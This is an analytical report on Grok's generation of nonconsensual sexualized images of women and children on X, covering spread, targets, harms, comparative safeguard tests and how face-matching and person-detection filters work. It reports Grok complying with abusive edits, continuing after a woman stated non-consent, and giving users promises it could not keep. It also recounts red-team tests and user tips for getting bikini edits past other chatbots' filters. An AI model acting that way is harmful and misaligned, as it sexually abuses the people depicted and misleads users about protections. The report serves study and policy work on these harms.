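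The most direct evidence comes from threads Bouchaud described in which teenagers, mostly girls, posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless. Other users, apparently men, then added their own requests. Bouchaud listed five of these under one post, ranging from mockery to explicit sexual abuse, and Grok complied with all of them. Those users could see that Grok was already editing the photo, and they could probably see each other's requests. However, they could all have reached the post through a link shared in a private group.

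A researcher could test whether seeing one of these edits leads people to request more of them by comparing users who had seen one with similar users who had not. X has the records for this comparison but hasn't published one.

### Does ranking spread the pictures further?

The trending topic in the Swift case is a documented example of X's systems drawing attention to sexual deepfakes. There is no comparable public evidence for Grok's images. The European Commission is investigating X's recommender systems together with Grok but has not released findings on how those systems treated the images.

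The closest available measurements concern misinformation. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that misleading posts on X with AI-generated material received 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more impressions than misleading posts without it, after controlling for features of the post and the account. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that, among misinformation posts with images, the AI-generated share was 1.56 times as large in the most viral 1% of posts each month as it was overall.

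These results make it plausible that AI images spread widely, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking algorithms. A post may get more impressions because an algorithm favored it, because people chose to repost it, or because the algorithm showed it to more people who then reposted it. A fake news photo also spreads partly because people believe it. When Grok posts a picture in reply to a public request, everyone can see that it is fake, so people who share it do so for other reasons.

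Research on how sexual deepfakes spread has mostly looked at places where people go to find them. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums that keep such material in its own sections. They examined what happened in spring 2025, when the Take It Down Act was about to become law and MrDeepFakes shut down. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a synthetic control, a blend of other pornographic sections on the same forums. Users shared and requested more deepfakes, and in some cases new contributors arrived.

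The two events happened about a week apart, so the study can't show which one mattered. It suggests that people who lose one source look for another, and that requests are a social activity on forums too. But forum members chose to be there, so their behavior is a poor guide to what happens when the same kind of picture appears in the replies to a holiday photo.

### What X lets researchers see

Much of this uncertainty comes from limited access to X's data. Fontana and colleagues applied for access under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to share public data with qualifying researchers who study systemic risks, such as gender-based violence. X refused, so the researchers used a method that they acknowledge probably broke its rules and describe as a last resort.

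AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog organization, had a similar experience before the surge, according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*. It was building a system to detect accounts and apps that promote undressing tools, and asked X for data in June 2025. X replied that the application did not show a connection to the systemic risks listed in the Act. It had sent other researchers the same reply, word for word. AlgorithmWatch complained in July, wrote to individual staff members and got no answer. Apple and Google gave it access to data from their app stores fairly easily, while Meta attached conditions that Marsh considers burdensome.

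Marsh is a party to this dispute, and the only account of X's reasoning is that stock refusal. Still, the Commission reached a similar view when it fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Musk is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has announced it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

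In July 2026, X and the European Commission agreed on a plan, which the Commission announced in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Eunews reported that X will offer eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from extracting public data. X has six months to do this, until about mid-January 2027. According to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), the board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan inadequate overall.

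If X keeps its promises, researchers could count the views and reposts of any Grok pictures that are still online. They would not get records of which edits users saw before requesting their own, because those aren't public. X's three annual risk reports don't provide this information either, since none of them assessed Grok, as Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. For pictures that users or X have deleted, view counts may exist only in X's internal data. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve its data on Grok until the end of the year, about two weeks before the deadline for giving researchers access.

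## Who is targeted, and what does it do to them?

Most people who make NSII with Grok target one person. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok granted such a request. Of these, 85.9% had one target and 11.6% had two. The researchers used the Qwen3.5 model to label each target's apparent gender and public role. It labeled 80.9% of targets as feminine-presenting and 19.1% as masculine-presenting. Two people checked 200 of the targets by hand and found that the model's gender labels were 99.5% accurate.

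Men make up a larger share of the targets here than in older deepfakes. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos are women. Some of the requests about men look like mockery. Donald Trump and Elon Musk were among the most frequent targets. Trump was a target in 20 of the Grok conversations, and one user asked for a picture of him in a bunny costume. A defender of free expression could reasonably call such a picture a political cartoon, but that is harder to say of the same edit to a stranger's holiday photo.

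The model classed 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals, 6.2% as adult-content creators, 5.3% as politicians and 16.7% as "other". These labels were only 52% accurate, far less than the ones for gender, and the two people checking them often disagreed. It is hard to tell from a photo and a short profile whether a woman with a few thousand followers is a content creator or a private individual.

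Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative figure for private individuals, because the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it may also have labeled some small content creators as private, and the researchers don't report which mistake was more common. The model probably distinguished famous people from everyone else more reliably, since most of its errors were among private individuals, content creators and "other". About 29% of the targets were celebrities or politicians, and the rest were less famous or not famous at all. Requests for famous people were also spread across many people. The two most frequent targets, both American entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total.

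### Who asks

Of the 839 users, 170 made more than one confirmed request, and together they accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users made 309 requests (20.3%), an average of about 34 each in 37 days, or nearly one a day.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's public conversations. Some of the 669 users who appear once in the data had probably made other requests that the sample missed. Fontana and colleagues don't report whether repeat requesters targeted the same woman each time or different women. Someone who alters one woman's photos every day is harassing her in particular, and she may have reason to fear him offline as well.

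The study of Grok can't show why people make these requests, but interviews with users of other tools offer some evidence. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten Australian adults, eight men and two women, who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexualized deepfakes. Several described what they did as a joke or an experiment, and some mentioned how easy the tools were to use. One said that he and the others involved hadn't thought about the woman's perspective because they didn't expect the picture to reach her.

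Someone who tags Grok under a woman's own post can't use that excuse, because X normally notifies her. He either doesn't care whether she sees the picture or wants her to see it. Samantha Smith, a journalist whose photos users had altered, believes the second. "They do it because it's not consensual", she wrote in a post quoted in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she’s considering legal action* (Nolan, 2026).

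### How a network singles someone out

A woman's X account links her name and opinions to her photos, sometimes going back years, and to her followers. A user who dislikes something she wrote can pick a photo from her profile and have Grok post an altered version in her replies.

People can become targets without posting anything themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that even when a person has no X account, someone else can post a picture of them or their child.

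Julie Yukari, the musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she ignored the first requests to alter her photo because she assumed the chatbot would refuse. After she protested, more users joined in and asked for more explicit versions. A target's complaint on X is a public post that gives hostile readers a reason to make more pictures and a place to put them, whereas a complaint about a standalone tool doesn't reach the tool's other users.

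Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, had a similar experience. She told Nolan that she found sexualized pictures of herself and replied to Grok that she did not consent. Grok acknowledged this but kept producing images, which became more explicit. One still had her toddler's backpack in the background. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026) reports that she also said Grok had undressed photos of her as a child, and gives her age in them as 14.

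St. Clair, who later sued xAI, says that X took away her paid subscription after she complained. Punishment by the company would be more serious than punishment by other users, but her statement is the only evidence for it. X has not confirmed a reason. The explanation that circulated, that she had broken the terms of service, was speculation generated by Grok and quoted in NDTV's *Mother of Musk's child claims her X subscription revoked*.

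Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, became a target after criticizing the practice. On January 6, 2026, she wrote on X that using AI to strip women without consent was a form of sexual assault. Users began asking Grok for such images of her around January 11, and she objected publicly the next day, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her lawsuit against xAI also describes a video based on one of her television interviews, which a politician cannot easily keep offline.

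The first requests came five days after her criticism, which suggests that users were punishing her for it. They may also have chosen her because she was in the news. The users didn't need to coordinate, since anyone who read one request could make another.

Other users tried to protect themselves in advance. Dawn found several, including the Pakistani journalist Asad Ali Toor, who had publicly told Grok not to alter their photos. Grok replied that it would respect their wishes, but St. Clair's experience shows that such replies offered little protection. A chatbot can generate a promise even when no system records it and checks later requests against it.

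### What the research on harm shows

The largest interview study of this kind of abuse predates Grok. For *It’s Torture for the Soul* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 adults in Britain, Australia and New Zealand between November 2017 and July 2018. Someone had made or shared a sexual image of each of them without consent, or threatened to share one. The researchers recruited most of them through advertisements, social media groups and personal networks. Nearly nine in ten participants were women, and about two-thirds were under 30.

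McGlynn and colleagues grouped participants' accounts into five kinds of harm. Many participants described "social rupture", a break that divided their lives into before and after. "Constancy" means that the harm has no end, because a picture can always resurface. "Existential threat" is the resulting watchfulness, and some participants repeatedly searched pornography sites for images of themselves. "Isolation" is withdrawal from friends, family and the internet. "Constrained liberty" means that women felt unsafe in public and limited what they did there.

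McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of the abuse did not determine how badly it affected someone. But very few of the 75 people in their sample had been the subject of digitally altered images, too few to establish whether fakes do as much damage as real pictures. The people who answered the study's advertisements may also have been more badly affected than most.

Flynn and colleagues addressed the first problem by interviewing only people with experience of sexualized deepfakes. Besides the ten perpetrators, they interviewed 15 victims, 11 women and four men, whom a recruitment company found through its database. The victims' interviews took place on Zoom in June 2024 and averaged 48 minutes. They described much the same harms as victims in the earlier study, including anxiety, depression, shame and fear of losing work. Some also feared physical attack.

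Victims of the fakes also had to prove that the pictures were not of them, a problem that real images don't cause. One woman told her manager that an OnlyFans page in her name was fake, and he replied that he had thought it was a side business. Another said that the man who made the images kept insisting they were really her and that nobody else would know the difference.

This burden of proof is probably lighter for Grok's pictures in the original thread, where readers can see the request next to the result. But anyone can save a picture and post it elsewhere without the request, and then the burden returns. Much of the harm also doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real. Yukari knew that everyone could see how users had made hers, and still told Reuters that she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine".

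Some of Flynn and colleagues' participants were distressed at not knowing how far a picture had spread, and one said the uncertainty hurt as much as the image itself. A chatbot's public reply on X can remove some of that uncertainty, because the woman pictured may learn of the image within minutes and can see at least some of the people reacting to it, but she still can't find out who has saved a copy.

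### Do targets withdraw from public life?

St. Clair told Nolan that the abuse was pushing women out of public debate. Interview studies support part of this claim. Some of McGlynn and colleagues' participants deleted all their online profiles, and others came back online but posted less. Among the women Flynn and colleagues interviewed, one gave up social media and another now shares photos almost entirely in private messages.

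Some victims withdraw because other people pressure them to. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, active in several voluntary organizations, whose peers circulated sexual images with her face on them. Others pressured her to resign from all the organizations, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She considered going to the police but feared that a complaint would draw more attention to the pictures. Because of this kind of social pressure, an image considered mild in one country could be ruinous in another.

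In late 2025, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, surveyed women who were activists, journalists or other public communicators. The sample included more than 640 women from 119 countries, according to Euronews' *Virtual rape AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026). Six percent said they had been victims of deepfakes, and 41% said they censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026). The 41% figure covers online abuse of every kind, so it can't show how much self-censorship deepfakes cause.

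Nobody appears to have measured whether women whose photos Grok altered later posted less or left X. News reports are weak evidence on this, because reporters mostly hear from people willing to speak, such as St. Clair and Asato, who both became more outspoken and went to court. A woman who quietly deleted her account in January would not appear in those reports or in a study of public posts.

### Children

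The best study of who is targeted, by Fontana and colleagues, did not label ages, so it can't show how many targets were children. In the counts from around New Year, apparent minors made up a small share of a very large number of images. Reuters identified several cases involving children but could not establish the ages of most of the women it saw. Dawn reported that users had targeted a 14-year-old actress. St. Clair's childhood photos are a further complication, because she was an adult by then but the picture showed a child.

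Many children, like adults, are easy to target because someone has posted pictures of them. Some of the teenagers in Bouchaud's study had posted their own pictures and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Other children appear in photos that relatives or schools put online, and may never learn that a stranger has altered one.

Classmates are another source of the abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that schools have reported students using nudifying apps on their peers, mostly girls. Estimates of how many young people this affects vary widely. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, in which 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, or about one in 17, said they had been victims of sexualized deepfakes. They also cite a study by Steel in which 36.3% of respondents aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without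 consent. The methods differ too much to average the two figures meaningfully.

For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites over 14% among 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, but that includes threats and images altered without AI. Young people may face a higher risk than adults, but the surveys differ too much to establish this.

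Research on how these images affect children is at an early stage. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the material is entirely synthetic. It is not yet clear whether such material causes a distinct pattern of trauma. Some of the children depicted had already suffered abuse offline, and offenders now use AI to make new images of them from the old ones, so removing the original pictures no longer ends their exposure.

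## Is the placement to blame, or weak safeguards?

Fortune gave two causes for the flood of images on X: Musk markets Grok as edgier than rivals that have more safeguards, and Grok's pictures are public, so they spread easily. If the placement is the main cause, a network shouldn't let any chatbot reply to people's posts with altered photos of them, however good its filters are. If weak safeguards are the main cause, xAI could leave Grok on X and make it refuse more requests.

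The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If placement matters most, an image generator embedded in a social network should do more harm than a standalone one with similar safeguards. If safeguards matter most, Grok's own website and app should do about as much harm as Grok on X, and an embedded chatbot with strong safeguards should do little harm.

| | Weak safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
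|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Grok on X around New Year; Meta's celebrity chatbots in 2025 | Meta's assistant in 2026 |
| Standalone | Grok's website and app; models that anyone can download | ChatGPT; Gemini |

These cases differ in other ways besides placement and safeguards, including who uses the tools and for what. "Harm" can also mean how many pictures people make, how explicit the pictures are or how many people see them, and whether placement or weak safeguards are to blame depends on which of these is meant.

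### Grok away from X

On January 7, 2026, Wired reported that people were using Grok's website and app to make images and videos far more graphic than anything Grok's account posted on X. The material showed full nudity and sexual acts, and some of it depicted female celebrities. AI Forensics had recovered about 800 items made this way and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, also said that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

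Later that month, AI Forensics described an analysis of two thousand user conversations with Grok. The vast majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity, and it included deepfakes of political figures.

The recovered items are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of Grok's private output was sexual. An explicit picture is also not necessarily NSII. xAI offered a "spicy" mode for adult content, and a defender of the product could fairly point out that a nude of an invented adult has no victim. But the celebrities and politicians were real people. The evidence also fits the prediction about safeguards well, because the pictures on Grok's own site were more explicit than those on X, even though Grok had no audience there.

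The gap grew in mid-January, when images of people wearing little clothing became much rarer on X. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding pictures from Grok Imagine of people who appeared to be minors. In June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), Wired found that xAI's platform was still hosting sexual deepfakes of prominent women. xAI then removed the links Wired had found.

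Public scrutiny may explain why Grok was tamer on X. If so, the placement that exposed women to these pictures also pushed the company to restrict them.

### The same requests to four chatbots

Reuters ran the most direct test of safeguards, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person in the photo was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In one, a reporter told Grok that a shy colleague had survived childhood abuse, and Grok still produced the pictures.

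Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, or 76% overall. The reporters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to Grok or chance. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Its other failures to comply included error messages, no response and images of a different person.

Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. By then Grok's public account had largely stopped making such pictures, so Reuters's results for Grok reflect private use. None of the chatbots had an audience, so the difference between them must come mostly from their safeguards.

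However, the test was easy in one respect, because the reporters told the chatbots that the person had not consented. Few people making such requests on X would do that. A filter that relies mainly on the wording of a request could catch the reporters' requests and miss a short one that doesn't mention consent.

A larger benchmark suggests that commercial filters do rely heavily on the words of a request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 images with nine written instructions each, some harmless and some harmful, and sent all 5,940 combinations to four image editors. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 81.6%. Alibaba's Qwen blocked 7.2% when the researchers used its online service and none when they ran the downloadable model on their own computers.

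Gemini and GPT Image allowed harmful edits at almost the same rate whether the original image was safe or unsafe. Gemini, for example, allowed 13.1% of harmful edits to safe images and 12.7% of those to unsafe ones. GPT Image refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although a moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky. The researchers suspect that particular keywords trigger refusals.

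Yang and colleagues did not test Grok, and sexual content was only one of their eleven categories of risk. They recorded whether a system returned a picture, and some of those pictures may have been harmless. Still, all four systems they tested were outside any social network, so placement can't explain any of the variation in the share of harmful requests they blocked, which ranged from zero to 87%.

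The stronger safeguards also have gaps. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, relayed a Wired report that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, days before the surge on X. Users had been trading tips in a Reddit thread that has since been deleted. The episode drew far less attention than Grok's, perhaps because there were fewer pictures, but also because nobody outside the companies could count them.

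### Meta's chatbots

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has built image generators into all three. In one clear failure, these services hosted dozens of chatbots that posed as celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission, as Reuters found in August 2025. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, and a Meta employee had made at least three. KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* has the full report.

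When testers asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots based on adults produced photorealistic images of those people in bathtubs or lingerie. A chatbot based on a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the tools should not have made any of these images. He blamed the lingerie pictures on Meta's failure to enforce its policies, which allow images of public figures but prohibit nude, intimate or sexually suggestive ones.

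Meta therefore had an embedded generator with poorly enforced rules, as X did a few months later, but no comparable flood of images followed. This may be because Meta's chatbots lacked two of the features that made Grok dangerous to ordinary women. They answered in a chat, so other people saw a picture only if the user shared it, as one did with images of Anne Hathaway. The chatbots that Reuters tested also made pictures of the celebrities they imitated, whereas Grok would alter a photo of any stranger.

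In July 2026, Meta briefly let users of its new image model, Muse Image, tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out if they objected. In Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face*, a reviewer tried three usernames before finding an account whose settings allowed it. The tool then produced a picture that looked a lot like the real person.

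Meta told Axios that the tool had built-in protections against sexual images of real people. The critics Axios quoted, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the talent agency CAA, objected mainly that Meta was using people's faces without asking. Meta withdrew the tagging feature on July 10, three days after launch, and wrote in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". Users can still edit photos they supply.

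For those three days, Meta combined easy access to strangers' likenesses with safeguards that were, on paper, much stronger than Grok's. The criticism was about consent rather than a wave of sexual pictures, as we would expect if weak safeguards were to blame. But three days is a short trial, and Muse Image delivered its pictures to the requester, so any sexual ones that got past the filters could have stayed out of public view.

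Llama's refusals in the Reuters test are better evidence that Meta's protections work, but they don't prove that Meta improved, because the requests were different. In 2025 the testers asked chatbots imitating celebrities for pictures of those celebrities, and in 2026 they asked for edits to photos of private people. Meta has since launched a personal agent, also called Muse (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). No published test appears to show how the agent responds to requests for sexual images of real people.

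### What continues without a built-in chatbot

People also make NSII in large quantities where the network has no generator of its own. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 41 days of posts (January 27 to March 8) from 4chan's anonymous "Adult Requests" board and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items, about a third of them videos.

Anyone can download and run most of the models behind this material. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images that the researchers traced to a model, and a model called Wan for 66.5% of the videos. Once such a model is on someone's computer, its developer can't add a filter or suspend an account. People also use commercial services. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) lists both web-hosted commercial models and locally run ones among the tools for making NSII, and Cui and colleagues found links on the board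 to general-purpose services, including Grok.

Cui and colleagues classed most of the items (55.8%) as showing people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The size of the shift is uncertain because their classifier was only 88% accurate on a test set and the earlier studies looked at places that favored celebrities. But three-quarters of the board's 16,876 requests were for non-celebrities, and some of the people who made the fakes insisted on such targets. This shows that users were willing to target private individuals without Grok's help.

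The board is an imperfect example of life without an embedded chatbot because it works rather like one. A requester posts a photo and a description, and someone with the right software replies in the same thread with a fake. Unlike a chatbot, the supplier is a person with limited time. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests to a response, although they think the true rate is higher because their face matching missed some. Pictures of non-celebrities also rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and the women in them may never find out they exist.

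The study's best evidence for the placement explanation is that requests peaked when the most productive supplier, who posted 780 items, opened new threads. Active suppliers had also started all five of the busiest threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that seeing someone grant requests encourages people to make more. Suppliers might also open threads when the board is already busy, but if Cui and colleagues are right, the effect should be stronger for Grok, which was always available and answered within minutes.

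The 4chan board's total works out at about 590 items a day, while Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok, at its peak, was posting around 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, over 300 times as many. Like the 84-fold comparison with deepfake sites, this one mixes categories, since the 4chan items were sexually explicit and most of Grok's pictures were not. X also has a much larger audience than one 4chan board. Some of the difference must come from having a free and automatic supplier on a major network, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

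### How far the evidence separates the two

Safeguards best explain whether a chatbot produces a nonconsensual image. In the Reuters test, Grok fulfilled three-quarters of the requests and its rivals fulfilled none. Grok's own site was also more permissive than its account on X.

Grok's placement in a social network best explains who sees the pictures. Better safeguards would reduce the number of pictures Grok posts in public threads, but would not change what happens to the ones it still posts.

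It is much less clear what determines how many people request these images. Placement makes asking easier and weak safeguards make it worthwhile, so together they made the surge possible. But something else started it, because both were already in place in May 2025, more than seven months earlier, when reporters found only dozens of users making such requests.

Tighter safeguards may not be the only reason minimal-attire images on X fell in January. Grok remained built into X while the rules were tightened, but X had also just stopped non-paying users from requesting images. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards. The trend for such images may have been fading anyway.

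No controlled comparison of embedded and standalone generators appears to exist. Fontana and colleagues studied only Grok on X, and neither Reuters nor Yang and colleagues varied the placement. A proper test would randomly assign users to two groups, give both the same model and filters, post one group's images publicly and deliver the other's privately, and compare how many requests for NSII each group made. Publishing abusive images would make the experiment unethical, but a company could block them all and still count the requests. xAI could run that version because it controls both Grok and X.

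## How do filters that protect particular people work?

A filter meant to stop NSII has to determine whether the picture shows a real person, or at least someone on a list of protected people, and whether the edit would sexualize that person. It should refuse the request when both are true. If a user asks a chatbot to put the woman at the party in a winter coat, the edit can go ahead because it doesn't sexualize her. If he asks for an invented cartoon character in lingerie, no real person is shown, so the service's general rules on adult content apply. X's rule of January 14, under which Grok's account should no longer show real people in revealing clothing, depends on both checks.

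Neither question is about consent, so a fashion model who wants a swimwear edit of herself gets the same two answers as a stranger who wants one of her. Some companies therefore let people record their permission.

### Blocked names

The simplest way to protect particular people is a list of names. The service checks the text of each request and refuses if it contains a name on the list. This helps people whom users have to name, which in practice means famous people. A model can draw a well-known actress from her name alone because her face appeared many times in its training data.

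OpenAI used to try to stop its DALL·E models from making any image of a public figure. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the company dropped that approach in March 2025 to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Users could now generate images of adult public figures, subject to rules against erotic and other harmful content, and public figures who objected could opt out. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that people rarely consider the good ideas that nobody gets to try when a model refuses. The Decoder reported that she also thought employees of AI labs should not decide what other people may create.

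That is a reasonable argument for allowing a cartoon of a president. But an opt-out protects only people who know about the tool and opt out before someone uses it on them.

Lists of protected names do almost nothing to stop photo edits, because the requester doesn't have to name the woman in the photo. No company appears to publish an error rate for its list, and a good score on requests that name celebrities would be little evidence of how well the list blocks edits.

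### Matching faces against a list

A face-matching filter examines the picture instead of the words. Software finds the face in the source photo and converts it into a face embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The service compares this embedding with those it has already computed for everyone on its protected list, and gets a similarity score for each comparison. If the highest score is above a fixed similarity threshold, the service treats the photo as a picture of the matching person. It can run the same check on the finished image, which also catches a celebrity whom the model drew from a written description.

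The software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it decides that pictures of two different people show the same person, so a protective filter blocks an edit of someone who isn't on its list. In a false non-match, it fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person, so the filter lets through an edit of someone who is on the list. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) gives the standard definitions of both errors.

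A stricter threshold for matching faces reduces false matches but makes the filter miss more of the people it protects, and a looser one does the opposite. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes this trade-off for searches in which the person may not be on the list. This is the usual case for an image editor, since most photos that users upload will show people who aren't on it.

Long lists make the problem much worse. Let f be the chance that comparing two different people produces a false match. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − f. If a photo shows someone who isn't on the list, the software compares it with all N enrolled faces. Assuming the comparisons are independent, the chance that every one of them comes out right is (1 − f)^N, so:

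chance of at least one wrong match ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^N

Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, checking a face against a million enrolled faces has about a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong match (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000). The table shows the result for other values.

| Enrolled faces | f = 1 in 25,000 | f = 1 in 1 million | f = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
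| 100,000 | 98% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 12 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 11% |

A list of a thousand celebrities is therefore manageable with ordinary software, but a list of a million ordinary users needs a far stricter threshold, which misses more of the people it should protect. The last row gives the size of the largest list in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells face recognition and scored well in those tests. Strict thresholds also miss fewer people than they used to. Slides by Grother of NIST show broad improvement between 2017 and 2026 in the rate of false non-matches at a false-match rate of one in a million.

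The formula is only approximate because the comparisons aren't independent. Some people resemble many others on the list and some resemble nobody, which lowers the average chance of a wrong match but concentrates the errors on certain people. Still, it is well established that longer lists reduce accuracy. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which accuracy fell steadily as lists grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people, because a longer list is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

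Error rates also differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false match rates vary by age, sex and race even in pristine photos, mainly because some faces are anatomically similar. Verihubs, an identity-verification vendor, cites an extreme example from a NIST report. At a threshold that gave one false match in 25,000 among Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate among Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35. By the formula above, a list of 100 women from that group would wrongly match about 94% of the other women in the group. For a list of 100 of the Polish men, the figure would be 0.4%. Verihubs adds that the rate of misses depends more on the algorithm than on the group.

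How much a wrong match matters depends on what the service does next. If the service only refuses sexualized edits, a wrong match does little harm. It protects a woman who never enrolled, and with a very long list the filter starts to work like a ban on such edits of anyone. If the service refuses every edit of people on the list, wrong matches will annoy many users by blocking harmless changes, such as fixing the lighting. If it alerts the enrolled person, a wrong match could send her a sexual picture of a stranger.

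No developer of an image generator appears to have published either error rate for its public-figure filter. NIST's results are an imperfect substitute because the tests IDEMIA describes use mugshots and visa photos, which are easier to match than a party snapshot taken from the side in poor light.

### Refusing to sexualize anyone who looks real

A service can avoid lists by protecting everyone in a photograph. To do this, it needs a classifier that separates photos of people from drawings, paintings and empty landscapes.

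In 2025, OpenAI published test results for a classifier that detects photorealistic people in images. Of the nearly 4,000 test images, 2,033 showed a photorealistic person. The classifier found 99% of these, missing about 20, and 90.5% of the images it flagged were correct. It wrongly flagged about 210 of the images without one, or roughly one in nine.

OpenAI's classifier was worse at telling adults from children. It correctly labeled 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. OpenAI built it mainly to find minors, because the company did not allow users to edit photos of children at launch. A young-looking adult might have been unable to edit a picture of herself because the classifier misclassified her as a child.

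This is the only method for answering the first question that covers the woman at the party as well as it covers a film star. Nobody has to enroll, and the service doesn't need to identify her.

A filter can't distinguish a real person from a realistic picture of an invented one. Fontana and colleagues found that people have trouble with this too. A cautious service would treat both as real, which would stop adults from making erotic art of photorealistic invented people or revealing pictures of themselves. These losses seem modest next to the harm, but they grow quickly if a company refuses every edit of a real person, including giving them a new haircut or removing a stranger from a holiday photo.

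### Letting people register their own likeness

OpenAI's Sora was the most prominent attempt to build consent into a generator. It was also a social network where people made short AI videos and shared them in a feed, so it faced some of the same problems as Grok on X.

Sora users could register their face and voice as a "character", a feature OpenAI first called a cameo. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), owners decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see every video the character appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete or report any of them. An optional stricter setting limited major changes to the owner's appearance and depictions of the owner in embarrassing situations. OpenAI also tried to block depictions of public figures who hadn't registered.

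The block did not always work. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his permission. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards after talks with him and his union (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*). Dead people posed a separate problem because they can't register or refuse. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

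*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, criticizes this approach because it leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. Cranston had a union to help him and the King family could get a company's attention, but a private person with the same complaint would have had neither.

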